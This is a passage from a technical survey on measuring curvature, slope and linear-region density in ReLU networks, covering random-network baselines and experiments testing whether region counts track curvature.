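Some papers also call mean slope "total variation", which can be confusing because the total variation of f, ∫|f′|, measures slope, while the total variation of f′, ∫|f″|, measures curvature. For the tent, these are 2 and 4.

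### Measuring departure from a straight line

The absolute deviation of Gamba and colleagues compares the network to a straight line. On the segment between two inputs x₀ and x₁, let a(x) be the affine function that equals f at both ends. The absolute deviation is

∫ |f(x) − a(x)| dx,

with the integral running along the segment. For a network with several outputs, they compute one value per output and take the norm of the resulting vector. The line search from the previous section gives the exact boundaries, so the integral is a sum of simple pieces and costs little more than the search itself.

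For the tent on the segment from 0 to 2, the straight line is zero and the absolute deviation is the area under the tent, which is 1. A single slope jump c at distance s from one end of a segment of length L contributes |c|s(L − s)/2. With several jumps, the absolute deviation is at most the sum of these areas, because jumps in opposite directions partly cancel. Adding the 100 tiny neurons to the tent changes its absolute deviation by less than 0.00001.

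Under this formula, the same jump counts for less near the end of a segment than in the middle, so the tent's jumps at 0 and 2 contribute nothing here. Longer segments also give much larger values. If the second derivative has a constant value κ, the absolute deviation is |κ|L³/12, so doubling the length multiplies it by eight. The result covers only the chosen directions. Gamba and colleagues call it a one-dimensional estimate and say that it is useful only along meaningful directions.

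They also consider it an advantage that absolute deviation depends on the offsets b as well as the slopes. But f is continuous, so the slopes and boundary positions already determine every offset, up to one constant that cancels in f − a. The advantage over mean slope seems instead to be that absolute deviation depends on where along the segment each slope occurs.

### Comparing Jacobians at nearby inputs

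LeJeune and colleagues measure what they call rugosity, or roughness. For a smooth network, it is the average size of the Hessian over the data, restricted to directions in which the data themselves vary. They assume that the data lie near a d-dimensional surface in input space. For images, small shifts and rotations give directions along this surface. For a ReLU network, they replace the Hessian with the difference between Jacobians a distance ε apart:

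C² = d/(n m ε²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖J(xᵢ + εuⱼ) − J(xᵢ)‖²,

where u₁, …, u_m are random unit vectors along the surface. This takes m + 1 Jacobians per input.

LeJeune and colleagues trained image classifiers with and without data augmentation, which adds shifted and mirrored copies of the training images, and found that it affected curvature and slope differently. For a residual network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, augmentation reduced the rugosity measure C² on the training data from 0.43 to 0.10, while the mean slope rose slightly, from 105.0 to 107.3. Test accuracy rose from 84.9% to 91.0%, but the lower rugosity probably did not cause this improvement. Penalising rugosity directly during training reduced it but did not generally improve test accuracy, and stronger penalties lowered accuracy.

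C² depends heavily on ε. For the tent, with inputs spread evenly from 0 to 2, it equals 2.5/ε for any ε up to 1, which is 25 at ε = 0.1 and 250 at ε = 0.01. As ε shrinks, the chance that a step crosses a boundary falls in proportion to ε, but each crossing adds a term proportional to 1/ε², so the average grows without limit. On a fixed data set, however, C² is exactly zero once ε is smaller than the distance from every data point to the nearest boundary, because no step crosses one. LeJeune and colleagues also define a version that averages the size of the Hessian over inputs without squaring it, and this average settles at a finite value as ε shrinks.

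This makes one of their results hard to interpret. For plain convolutional networks, C² was nearly zero on the training data (about 10⁻⁹ for handwritten digits) but 0.036 on the test data. They conclude that the function is almost linear within ε of the training inputs. How remarkable that is depends on ε, which is missing from their list of experimental settings.

### The choice of step size

The cheapest estimate of curvature needs no Jacobians. It uses the network's output at three equally spaced points on a line:

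D(x, h) = [f(x + h) − 2f(x) + f(x − h)] / h².

This works for any activation function. For the tent at x = 0.9, it gives the following values:

| Step h | D(0.9, h) |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −5 |
| 0.9 | −1.98 |
| 2 | −0.45 |

Each of these values correctly describes how the function bends at one scale, set by the step size h. A slope jump c at distance r from x adds c(h − r)/h² to the estimate if r is smaller than h, and nothing otherwise. The smallest step does not reach the peak at x = 1, the step of 0.2 just crosses it, and the step of 2 reaches all three boundaries, whose jumps largely cancel. A curvature estimate for a ReLU network therefore means little without the step size.

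Smoothing the function first does not avoid the choice. If we blur the tent with a Gaussian of standard deviation σ, its second derivative at the peak is about −8 for σ = 0.1 and about −80 for σ = 0.01, although the total curvature is 4 in both cases. Very small steps also amplify rounding errors, because D divides them by h². An error of 10⁻⁷ in each output, typical of single-precision arithmetic, can produce an error of 0.4 in D when h = 0.001.

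The next table compares the measures on four functions. The averages use inputs spread evenly from 0 to 2, absolute deviation uses the segment from 0 to 2, and rugosity uses ε = 0.1.

| Measure | Tent | 10 × tent | Tent with 100 tiny neurons | f(x) = x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regions | 4 | 4 | 104 | 1 |
| Total curvature | 4 | 40 | 4.1 | 0 |
| Mean slope | 1 | 10 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Geometric complexity | 1 | 100 | 1.0 | 1 |
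| Absolute deviation | 1 | 10 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Rugosity C² | 25 | 2,500 | 25.0 | 0 |

All the measures except the region count change when we multiply the function by a constant. This is a drawback for classifiers because, as LeJeune and colleagues point out, multiplying all of a classifier's scores by a small enough positive constant makes its rugosity or mean slope as small as we like without changing its predictions. The units of the input also matter. Teney (2025) notes that total-variation values aren't comparable across data sets, because the distances between data points differ.

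Low average curvature also doesn't guarantee a sensible function. LeJeune and colleagues cite a result that some functions pass through every training point, are constant almost everywhere else, and still have an arbitrarily small integral of the Hessian's norm. A rough calculation shows how. With d inputs, a spike of height 1 and width r has second derivatives of about 1/r² over a volume of about rᵈ, so the integral is about rᵈ⁻², which shrinks with r when d is at least 3. Raising the Hessian's norm to a power p before integrating gives about rᵈ⁻²ᵖ, which doesn't shrink with r when p is at least d/2.

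### Curvature and the size of the weights

Many training procedures add a penalty on the sum of squared weights, known as weight decay. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, show what this penalty does to the function in a simple case. They consider ReLU networks with one input, one hidden layer and as many neurons as needed. The cost of a network is half the sum of its squared weights, not counting biases. They prove that the lowest possible cost of computing a function f is

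max( ∫|f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| ),

where f′(−∞) and f′(+∞) are the slopes far to the left and right.

The first term comes from balancing the weights of each neuron. A neuron with incoming weight w and outgoing weight a changes the slope by |aw| and adds (a² + w²)/2 to the weight penalty. This amount is at least |aw|, and equals it when the two weights have the same size, so the total penalty is at least the total curvature. The second term matters for functions with little curvature. The line f(x) = x has none, but a network still needs weights to compute it, for example as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). The penalty for this network is 2, which matches the formula.

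The tent is flat on both sides, so its lowest weight penalty (half the sum of the squared weights) should be its total curvature, 4. As written, its incoming weights are (1, 1, 1) and its outgoing weights are (1, −2, 1), which give a penalty of (3 + 6)/2 = 4.5. The penalty is above 4 because the second neuron's incoming and outgoing weights differ in size. If we multiply its incoming weight and bias by √2 and divide its outgoing weight by √2, it computes the same function, but its penalty falls from 2.5 to 2 and the total falls to 4.

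The 100 tiny neurons show why the formula concerns the *lowest* cost. With incoming weights of 1 and outgoing weights of ±0.001, they add about 50 to the cost. Balancing their weights reduces this to 0.1, which makes the total cost 4.1. A network's weight norm can therefore be much larger than the curvature of its function, at least until training has balanced the weights.

In this setting, a network that fits the data with the smallest penalty has as little total curvature as possible, unless the second term is larger. Savarese and colleagues prove that joining the data points with straight lines, with suitable slopes beyond the first and last points, is always one of the best solutions, but usually not the only one. If the slope has to rise from 0 to 1 between two places, one jump of 1 gives the same penalty as ten jumps of 0.1. They also trained networks with 20 and 100 neurons on the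 same ten points, and the two learned different functions with the same minimal penalty of 4.35. So the penalty limits total curvature but puts little constraint on the number of regions.

The result is harder to state for several inputs. Ongie and Soudry (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, raise the Laplacian (the sum of the second derivatives in each input direction) to the power (d + 1)/2, where d is the number of inputs, and apply it to the function. They then take the Radon transform, which integrates the result over each hyperplane, and relate the required weight norm to the size of this transform. Hyperplanes are a natural choice because a neuron in a single hidden layer bends the function along an entire hyperplane. For d = 1, the power is 1 and a hyperplane is a point, so the transform reduces to f″. Parhi and Unser (2025), in *Function-Space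 Optimality of Neural Architectures with Multivariate Nonlinearities*, extend this kind of theory to many other activation functions, again for shallow networks. None of these results shows that weight decay minimises curvature in a deep network.

### From hard to soft regions

Smooth activation functions spread the curvature over a neighbourhood of each boundary. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *From Hard to Soft*, derive some of them from ReLU by making the choice of region uncertain. A ReLU neuron takes the larger of its pre-activation z and 0. We can write its output as tz, where t is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. This choice does not depend on how close the input is to the boundary. They therefore let t be any number between 0 and 1, interpreted as the probability that the input is on the "on" side, and choose the t that maximises

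βtz + (1 − β)H(t).

H(t) = −t log t − (1 − t) log(1 − t) is the entropy of the choice, which is largest at t = ½. The parameter β, between 0 and 1, sets how much the larger output counts relative to the uncertainty. Setting the derivative to zero gives

t = σ(βz/(1 − β)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ).

The neuron's output is then zσ(βz/(1 − β)), which is the Swish activation. As β approaches 1, the output approaches ReLU. At β = 0.5, it is zσ(z), also called the sigmoid gated linear unit. As β approaches 0, t approaches ½ everywhere and the output approaches the line z/2.

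The width of the smoothed boundary depends on the neuron's scale. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves a ReLU network's function unchanged, but with Swish it makes the transition ten times narrower. Two networks that compute the same function with ReLU can therefore compute different functions after smoothing with the same β.

Hu and Balestriero (2025), in *Curvature Tuning*, use this kind of smoothing to adjust networks that have already been trained. They replace every ReLU with

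φ(x) = ½ xσ(βx/(1 − β)) + ½ (1 − β) log(1 + e^(x/(1 − β))).

The first half is Swish, which lies below ReLU, and the second half is softplus, a smooth function that lies above it. Either one alone would shift every layer's outputs in one direction, and these shifts could add up in a deep network. Averaging the two reduces this drift. The weights stay fixed, and β is the only number to choose.

Hu and Balestriero define curvature as the norm of the Hessian. They argue that it falls to zero as β goes from 1 to 0 because the network becomes linear, but the first version of their paper, from February 2025, is wrong about the endpoint. At β = 0 the formula gives φ(x) = x/4 + ½ log(1 + eˣ), which is still curved because of the softplus term. Applied to the tent, this function leaves a bump 0.12 high instead of a straight line.

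Curvature doesn't fall steadily between the endpoints either. At β = 1 the Hessian is zero except at the boundaries, so Hu and Balestriero's definition needs a smoothing scale there. Total curvature doesn't need one, and for the tent it rises from 4 at β = 1 to about 4.35 at β = 0.9, then falls to about 1.1 at β = 0.5. It first rises because the slope of Swish dips below 0 and overshoots 1 on either side of the boundary, and later falls because the three smoothed bends overlap and cancel. In a large network, boundaries may be close enough together for cancellation to dominate even at β = 0.9, but Hu and Balestriero report accuracy, not curvature.

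One experiment used image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with a new linear classifier fitted to their features for each of nine other data sets. Smoothing raised accuracy by 3.53% on average for the smallest network, ResNet-18, and by 0.77% for the largest, ResNet-152. These are relative gains, so going from 50% to 51% counts as 2%. The average chosen β was 0.80 for ResNet-18 and 0.95 for ResNet-152.

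These gains are probably too optimistic, because Hu and Balestriero chose β by its accuracy on the test set. They tried values from 0.5 upwards in steps of 0.01 and kept the best. Where no value helped, they report β = 1, the original network, so the reported accuracy could not fall below the original's. A fair test would choose β on separate data.

Their robustness figures need even more careful reading. They report that smoothing improved ResNet-50's accuracy on corrupted and deliberately manipulated images by an average of 348%. Nearly all of that average comes from one case, where accuracy rose from 0.3% to 9.3%. That gain is notable for a method that doesn't change the weights, but most of the others were small.

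For transformers, the argument covers only individual layers, since attention doesn't take the maximum of affine functions. Hu and Balestriero replaced GELU with ReLU in two small image transformers, trained them, and then applied the smoothing. This gave average relative gains of 2.43% and 3.33%. They acknowledge that the method does not directly apply to models such as Llama 3, whose activation functions don't fit the formula.

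## What networks with random weights lead one to expect

If a line between two images crosses 300 region boundaries, that number is hard to interpret unless we know how many the line would cross in an untrained network of the same shape. Averaging over random weights gives this baseline. The method comes from statistical physics, which predicts how large systems behave by averaging over their random details. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) applied it to deep networks in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, and proposed random networks as a null model, a baseline that could show what is special about trained ones.

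### Two inputs passing through the layers

Poole and colleagues draw each weight from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ_w²/n, where n is the number of inputs to the neuron, and each bias from a Gaussian with variance σ_b². A pre-activation is then a sum of many independent terms, so the pre-activations in a very wide layer follow a Gaussian distribution almost exactly. Mean-field theory describes the whole layer by the mean square q of this distribution and ignores individual neurons. If φ is the activation function and z a standard normal variable, the next layer has

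q_new = σ_w² E[φ(√q z)²] + σ_b².

For tanh, an S-shaped activation function with outputs between −1 and 1, q often settles within four layers at a value q* that is the same for all inputs.

A second equation follows two inputs at once. Let c be the correlation between their pre-activation vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Once q has settled,

c_new = (σ_w² E[φ(u₁)φ(u₂)] + σ_b²)/q*,

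where u₁ and u₂ are Gaussian with variance q* and correlation c. Identical inputs stay identical, so c = 1 always maps to 1. For inputs that are almost identical, the outcome depends on the slope of this map at c = 1:

χ₁ = σ_w² E[φ′(√q* z)²].

This multiplier is also the average factor by which one layer changes the squared length of a small perturbation. Nearby inputs converge as they pass through the layers if χ₁ is below 1 (the ordered phase) and separate if it is above 1 (the chaotic phase). In simulations of tanh networks with 1,000 neurons per layer, Poole and colleagues found good agreement with the theory, although correlations took about 20 layers to settle.

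### Curvature in each phase

If the inputs form a circle, each layer turns it into another closed curve. Let g be the squared speed at which the curve moves as the input goes around the circle, and let κ be its curvature, which is one over the radius of the circle that fits it best at a point. Unlike the curvature in the previous section, κ describes the shape of the curve of outputs. For wide networks, with g and κ rescaled to remove their dependence on width,

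g_new = χ₁g and κ²_new = 3χ₂/χ₁² + κ²/χ₁, where χ₂ = σ_w² E[φ″(√q* z)²].

The term κ²/χ₁ is there because enlarging a curve lowers its curvature. The other term is the bending that the activation function adds.

A large circle has a smaller κ than a small one but is no straighter, so a more useful measure is the total angle through which the curve turns, which is 2π for any circle. The squared rate of turning is κ²g, and multiplying the two equations gives

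(κ²g)_new = κ²g + 3(χ₂/χ₁)g.

Each layer therefore adds turning in proportion to g. For a smooth activation function with χ₂ above zero, this leads to the following behaviour as depth increases:

| | Ordered (χ₁ < 1) | Boundary (χ₁ = 1) | Chaotic (χ₁ > 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the curve | Shrinks exponentially | Stays the same | Grows exponentially |
| Curvature κ | Grows exponentially | Grows like √depth | Settles at a fixed value |
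| Total turning | Settles at a fixed value | Grows like √depth | Grows exponentially |

The curvature κ grows in the ordered phase only because the curve is shrinking, while in the chaotic phase the curve keeps getting longer without getting any straighter.

### ReLU at the boundary between the phases

The derivative of ReLU is 0 or 1 with equal probability when its input is a Gaussian with mean zero. The mean square of the derivative is therefore ½, and χ₁ = σ_w²/2 for any q. He initialisation, the usual choice for ReLU networks, gives the weights variance 2/n, so σ_w² = 2 and χ₁ = 1, exactly on the boundary. Without biases, q also stays the same from layer to layer.

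Inputs that start some distance apart still converge, because χ₁ describes only inputs that are almost identical. At this weight variance and without biases, the correlation map works out to

c_new = [√(1 − c²) + (π − arccos c)c]/π.

The correlation between two perpendicular inputs rises from 0 to 0.32, 0.49 and 0.60 over three layers of ReLUs, and the distance between them falls to 63% of its original value. In a very wide network, the line joining them keeps its length, so it must bend as its ends get closer together.

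The formula for χ₂ can't measure this bending. The second derivative of ReLU is zero except at the kink, where it is a Dirac delta. Ignoring the kink gives χ₂ = 0, which would mean that no layer adds turning. Including it makes χ₂ infinite, because the formula squares the second derivative.

The total turning grows without limit as the layer gets wider. When a circle centred at the origin passes through one random ReLU layer with n neurons and no biases, each neuron switches on once and off once, so the resulting curve has 2n corners. The average angle at a corner is about √(π/n), so the total is about 2√(πn). This is about 112 radians for 1,000 neurons and 354 for 10,000, compared with 6.3 for the original circle. The turns go in many directions and largely cancel, so the angle between the curve's directions at two given points still approaches a limit.

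Smoothing the ReLU makes χ₂ finite, but its value then depends on the amount of smoothing. For a ReLU network it seems better to add up the changes in slope at the boundaries and compare the total with the total for random networks of the same width.

### Does length grow with depth?

Raghu, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks*, measured how long a curve of inputs becomes after passing through a random network, and concluded that its length grows exponentially with depth. For ReLU networks with d layers of width k, their theorem says that the expected length grows at least as fast as

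(σ_w√k/√(k + 1))ᵈ.

At σ_w² = 2 this is a factor of about 1.41 per layer, or 32 after ten layers. But *Deep ReLU Networks Preserve Expected Length* (Hanin, Jeong and Rolnick, 2021) proves that the expected length does not grow with depth at this weight variance.

Part of the conflict comes from an error in the theorem by Raghu and colleagues. Their proof gives a factor of σ_w√k/(2√(k + 1)) per layer, but the theorem leaves out the 2. The omission changes the growth rate because the factor is raised to the power d. With the 2 restored, the bound falls to about 0.71 per layer, or 1/32 after ten layers, which is compatible with a shrinking curve. Hanin and colleagues report that Raghu and colleagues confirmed the error.

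The corrected result is also only a lower bound. In a very wide ReLU network, each layer actually multiplies the length by √χ₁ = σ_w/√2, which equals 1 at σ_w² = 2. Larger weights make the length grow exponentially. With a weight variance of 4/n, for instance, it grows by a factor of 1.41 per layer. The two papers' results therefore agree for large weights and conflict only for the initialisation that people normally use.

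Hanin and colleagues also calculate the effect of finite width. With n₀ inputs, n_L outputs and hidden layers of widths n₁, n₂ and so on, the expected ratio of output length to input length is approximately

C√(n_L/n₀) · exp(−⅝(1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + …)),

where C is slightly below 1 (0.95 for five outputs). The ⅝ comes from random variation between networks. A hidden layer of width n multiplies the squared length of a small step by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 5/n. The square root of this factor has a mean of about 1 − 5/(8n), and these small losses multiply from layer to layer. Twenty hidden layers of width 100 shorten a curve by about 12% on average, and twenty of width 10 by roughly 71%. Simulations with 500 random initialisations per architecture closely matched the theory.

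Individual networks can be far from the average. Twenty layers of width 100 multiply the squared length of a small step by a factor with mean 1 and standard deviation about 1.3. Comparing one trained network with the theoretical mean could therefore mislead. It is safer to initialise the same architecture many times, measure each copy on the same inputs, and compare the trained network with the whole range of results.

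At initialisation, this factor has the same distribution at every input and in every direction, so the length baseline does not depend on the structure of the data. If a trained network consistently stretches directions along the data more than random directions, training probably caused the difference.

### How many regions to expect

Hanin and Rolnick derive a similar average for the number of activation regions. Along a line, a neuron creates a boundary each time its pre-activation crosses a level set by its bias. To cross a randomly chosen level many times, the pre-activation would have to swing up and down repeatedly over a wide range, which requires steep slopes. If the slopes are moderate, each neuron adds a roughly constant number of boundaries per unit length, whichever layer it is in. For a network with N neurons and d inputs, where N is at least d, they prove that the average number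 of regions per unit volume is at most

(TN)ᵈ/d!.

The constant T depends on C_grad, which limits the typical size of the neurons' gradients, and C_bias, which limits how tightly the biases cluster around any value. The bound applies to cubes above a certain size. Depth affects the bound only through these constants, and C_grad stays moderate in random networks that are much wider than they are deep.

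Hanin and Rolnick also argue, without a full proof, that the whole input space contains about Nᵈ/d! regions on average. For two inputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons, this gives 96²/2 = 4,608, and their random networks had about that many. A layer's 32 lines can divide each existing region into at most 529 pieces, so three layers could produce up to 529³, or about 148 million regions, which is about 32,000 times the average. Along a line, there are about 96 regions on average and at most 33³ = 35,937.

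Weights that come close to the worst case are fragile. In one example from Hanin and Rolnick, a network with 3n + 4 neurons computes a sawtooth with 2ⁿ teeth. Adding random noise with standard deviation 0.1 to its weights and biases removes most of the teeth.

When there are more inputs than neurons, the average-case bound becomes 2ᴺ, the number of possible activation patterns. The bound is therefore uninformative for a network with 96 neurons and the 784 inputs of a digit image. For such networks, Hanin and Rolnick instead counted regions along lines and planes.

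The number of regions counted along a line also depends on where the line lies. Many of their lines passed through the origin, which represents a blank image, and their initial biases had a standard deviation of 0.001. With 784 inputs, half of the first-layer boundaries on such a line are within about 0.02 of the origin, and about 1% are more than 1 away. A typical digit image is about 9 away if pixel values run from 0 to 1. At initialisation, these counts therefore mostly describe inputs very close to the blank image. Multiplying all the biases by the same constant moves the boundaries without changing the total number of regions, so a baseline for region density has to use the real biases and the same part of the input space.

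The choice of activation function also matters. Raghu and colleagues found that in networks with large weights and hard tanh, a piecewise linear version of tanh, the number of switches along a curve grows exponentially with depth. This is consistent with Hanin and Rolnick's bound, because the gradients, and therefore C_grad, also grow exponentially.

### What changes after training

In Hanin and Rolnick's training runs on digit images, the number of regions along a line started close to the number of neurons, N. It fell slightly early in training and then recovered, staying within a small constant factor of its initial value over 20 passes through the data. The average distance from an input to the nearest boundary stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N.

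They also tried tasks on which extra regions should help. In one set of runs, they trained networks with three layers of 32 neurons to memorise random labels for random points in the plane. The number of regions rose above 4,608, and rose more when there was more to memorise, but again only by a small factor. On the hardest version of the task, training essentially failed.

The theory does not guarantee this stability. Training can make gradients larger, and C_bias depends on how widely each bias varies once all the other parameters are fixed. If training ties the biases closely to the weights, C_bias can become so large that the bound is useless.

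Curve length is less stable than the number of regions. Raghu and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, starting from σ_w² = 2. At first, length did not grow exponentially with depth, but it began to as the weights grew during training. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations within the network, reduced this growth.

Multiplying the tent by 10 made it steeper without changing its regions, and larger weights can do the same to a deep network. In a ReLU network with L layers of weights, multiplying all the weights by c and the biases in layer k by cᵏ leaves every region boundary in place and multiplies the output by cᴸ. With c = 1.1 and ten layers, all slopes and output lengths are multiplied by about 2.6. Real training does not scale all weights equally, and the two groups studied different networks, so this is only a possible explanation.

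More recent work suggests that the region baseline also fails close to the data. Patel and Montúfar's *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* reviews evidence that how much the regions change depends on how far training moves the weights. In the "kernel regime", where a network behaves almost like a linear function of its weights, the regions barely change. When a network learns new internal features, the region boundaries move substantially, and some such networks end up with few regions. *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* reports that the number of regions near the training data drops sharply late in training, and Patel and Montúfar ran similar experiments.

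These findings may be consistent with the earlier counts. Hanin and Rolnick's digit runs were short, and lines through the origin are mostly far from any image. Their longer runs counted regions across the whole plane, so a drop near the data could easily have gone unnoticed. The random baseline therefore seems reasonable for total counts after moderate training, at least in small fully connected networks, but not for the density of regions near the data after long training.

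One way to investigate a departure from the baseline is to shuffle the entries within each trained weight matrix, which preserves their sizes but destroys their arrangement. If the shuffled network gives the same measurement as the trained one, the sizes of the weights are probably enough to explain the departure. A later section covers averaging over weights close to the trained ones, which also preserves much of their arrangement.

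## Testing whether region counts track curvature

Hanin and Rolnick called region density a "convenient proxy" for smoothness because fitting complicated data seems to require many small regions. If they are right, a trained network should have more region boundaries where it bends sharply than where it is nearly straight.

### The argument from efficient fitting

Suppose we approximate a smooth function f of one input by straight pieces, each joining two points on the curve. On a piece of width h, the largest gap between the piece and the curve is about |f″|h²/8. If the gap may not exceed e, the widest piece we can use is

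h = √(8e/|f″|),

and the number of pieces we need over an interval is about

∫ √|f″(x)| dx / √(8e).

For sin x between 0 and π, the integral is about 2.40, so keeping the error within e = 0.001 takes about 27 pieces. They are 0.09 wide at the top of the curve, where it bends most, and about 0.28 wide near x = 0.1, where it is almost straight. We would need 36 pieces of equal width. If the joints may also be off the curve by up to e, 19 pieces are enough, and their spacing follows the same rule.

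An efficient fit therefore has more boundaries where the function bends more, but their density grows only with the square root of the curvature. The jump in slope between neighbouring pieces, about |f″|h = √(8e|f″|), grows at the same rate, and the product of density and jump is |f″|. A place with 100 times the curvature has ten times as many boundaries, each with a jump ten times as large. Counting boundaries would rank the two places correctly but understate the difference in their curvature.

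With several inputs, the result depends on how density is measured. If the function bends equally in all d directions, the boundary area per unit volume still grows like √|f″|, but the number of regions per unit volume grows like |f″| to the power d/2, because each region is narrower in every direction.

The ranking also depends on e being the same everywhere. With e = 0.0001, sin x needs about 85 pieces instead of 27, although the total curvature is close to 2 in both cases. Two networks that have learned the same function to different precision can therefore have very different counts, so the argument is stronger for comparing two places in one network than for comparing two networks.

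### Why a trained network need not be efficient

Training reduces the error on the data, but nothing in the usual procedure reduces the number of pieces. A random network has about as many boundaries on a line as it has neurons, regardless of where the target function bends. If we train a network with 100 neurons to compute f(x) = x, a single piece would be enough, but the boundaries can stay where they are as long as the jumps in slope are small or cancel out. Weight decay makes little difference, because it penalises the total size of the jumps and not their number.

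Boundaries also extend beyond where they are needed. To build a small bump in one corner of a two-dimensional input space, a network with one hidden layer needs several lines through that corner. These lines continue across the rest of the plane, where other neurons have to cancel their effect.

A trained network can still behave as the argument predicts. *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* includes an example with two inputs, where the target function is sin x₁ + cos x₂ for negative x₁ and zero elsewhere. After training, the boundaries are much denser on the curved half. But this is one small network, and the target also jumps at x₁ = 0, which the network can only approximate with a steep ramp. We need larger experiments to find out how often density follows curvature.

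### Region changes and slope in thousands of networks

In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) studied thousands of fully connected networks trained on four image data sets. They gave a formula for total curvature along a path, which adds up the changes in the Jacobian between closely spaced points. Instead of using this formula, they counted the neurons that switch along the path, partly because so many Jacobians would take a lot of computation. Their other measure was the mean norm of the Jacobian of the class probabilities, which describes slope.

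Within a single network, the two measures gave similar results. Novak and colleagues moved an input around an ellipse that passed through three training images of digits. The slope and the density of switches both dropped near each image. On random ellipses, which stay far from any real image, both were roughly constant.

Part of the drop in slope may come from measuring probabilities instead of scores. With two classes, the slope of the probability p is p(1 − p) times the slope of the difference between the scores. Moving from p = 0.5 to p = 0.999 therefore divides the slope by about 250, even if the scores change at the same rate. Using probabilities can't explain the drop in switches, because converting the scores into probabilities doesn't change the inputs at which the hidden neurons switch.

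The measures often gave different results when Novak and colleagues compared different networks. Among 2,160 networks that classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly, those with a lower slope tended to have a smaller generalisation gap, the difference between performance on training images and on new ones. The number of switches generally did not predict the gap, because it depended heavily on how many neurons the network had.

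Switch counts did better when the two networks being compared differed in only one setting. They changed in the same direction as the generalisation gap when the difference was random labels, data augmentation or the activation function, but not when one network trained on small batches and the other on the whole data set at once. Controlling for network size seems to remove much of the problem, but these experiments compare counts with slope and generalisation, not with curvature.

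### Density against absolute deviation

Gamba and colleagues ran a more direct test on two convolutional networks, VGG8 with 174,116 parameters and ResNet18 with 700,042. They trained both on CIFAR-10 and also trained VGG8 on CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes. Following Novak and colleagues, they built paths that stay close to realistic images. Each path is a closed loop of straight lines joining eight copies of a training image, shifted around a circle with a radius of four pixels. On 1,024 such loops, they counted the regions with their line search and computed the absolute deviation, the area between the network's output and a straight line. In VGG8, a loop crossed roughly 78,000 regions on average.

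They first checked whether absolute deviation behaves as a measure of non-linearity should. They replaced between 20% and 100% of the training labels with random ones, which should force the network to bend more to fit them. Deviation was lowest with clean labels and highest with 80% and 100% random labels, but it did not separate 40% from 60% for VGG8, or 60% from 80% for ResNet18. Data augmentation, which should make a network smoother, lowered the deviation.

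Next, they ranked the loops by density and by deviation and computed the rank correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Each value is an average over three training runs.

| Training | VGG8, CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | VGG8, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −0.15 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| With data augmentation | −0.08 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
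| 20% random labels | 0.04 | 0.21 | – |
| 40% random labels | 0.11 | 0.21 | – |
| 60% random labels | 0.18 | 0.25 | – |
| 80% random labels | 0.26 | 0.22 | – |
| 100% random labels | 0.14 | 0.27 | – |

Even the highest correlation, 0.27, means that one ranking accounts for only about 7% of the variance in the other. This is strong evidence against using density to predict deviation. Multiplying all the network's outputs by a constant doesn't change the ranking of the loops, so the weak correlation isn't due to output scale. Differences in loop length alone should also produce a positive correlation, because a longer loop should increase both the count and the deviation.

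The result leaves open whether density tracks total curvature. Bends that cancel over a short distance add little to absolute deviation, as the tent with 100 tiny neurons showed, but each one adds its full size to total curvature. Density might therefore correlate better with total curvature than with deviation. It would still be a poor guide to how far the network departs from a straight line between two similar images, which is often what people want to know.

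Gamba and colleagues also compared the same loop in two networks. They chose pairs in which the second network should be more non-linear than the first, and recorded how often each measure increased. These are their results for CIFAR-10:

| Change | Deviation increased | Density increased in VGG8 | Density increased in ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From clean labels to 20–100% random labels | 99–100% of loops | 0% | 78–100% |
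| From augmented to standard training | 98–100% | 66% | 3% |
| From untrained to trained | 100% | 96–100% | 79–100% |

With random labels, density fell on nearly every loop in VGG8 but rose on most loops in ResNet18. (One caption in the paper swaps the two architectures, but the text and table agree.) Without data augmentation, ResNet18 became more non-linear according to the deviation but had fewer regions on nearly all the loops. For VGG8, the 66% is an average over three runs with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, so the result depended on the run.

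Some of these comparisons are confounded. Gamba and colleagues trained their standard networks with weight decay and stopped at a fixed loss, but trained on random labels without weight decay until the network fitted every label. The labels were therefore probably not the only difference between the two groups. The comparison with untrained networks is also a weak test of deviation, because training usually makes the outputs larger and deviation grows with them. Density is still a poor proxy despite these problems, because the same change in training raised it in one architecture and lowered it in the other.

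In their last experiment, Gamba and colleagues trained versions of ResNet18 with base widths from 1 to 64 on CIFAR-10 with 20% random labels. As width increased, the error on new images fell, rose to a peak at width 16, and then fell again, a pattern known as double descent. Width 16 is the interpolation threshold, where the network was just large enough to fit all the training labels. Absolute deviation was low for the smallest networks, peaked at the same width, and then fell along with the error, while density rose with every increase in width.

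A likely reason is that wider networks have more neurons and therefore more boundaries, whatever function they compute. Networks beyond the threshold seem to divide the input space more finely while using increasingly similar affine maps in neighbouring regions. Dividing each count by the number of neurons would test density more fairly here, but it would not help with the random-label results, where the number of neurons stays the same.

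### Boundaries that leave the training data

The most favourable evidence for density comes from following one network through training. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk used the corner test described earlier to estimate the density of boundaries near training images, test images and random points. They found that density usually falls early in training, rises until the network fits the training data, and falls again much later.

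In one example, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk trained a network with four layers of 200 neurons on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. The final fall began after about 10,000 training steps, around the time the network began to correctly classify adversarial examples, which are images with small changes chosen to cause a mistake. They call this improvement "delayed robustness" because it comes long after the network has learned to classify ordinary images. They found similar behaviour in several convolutional networks.

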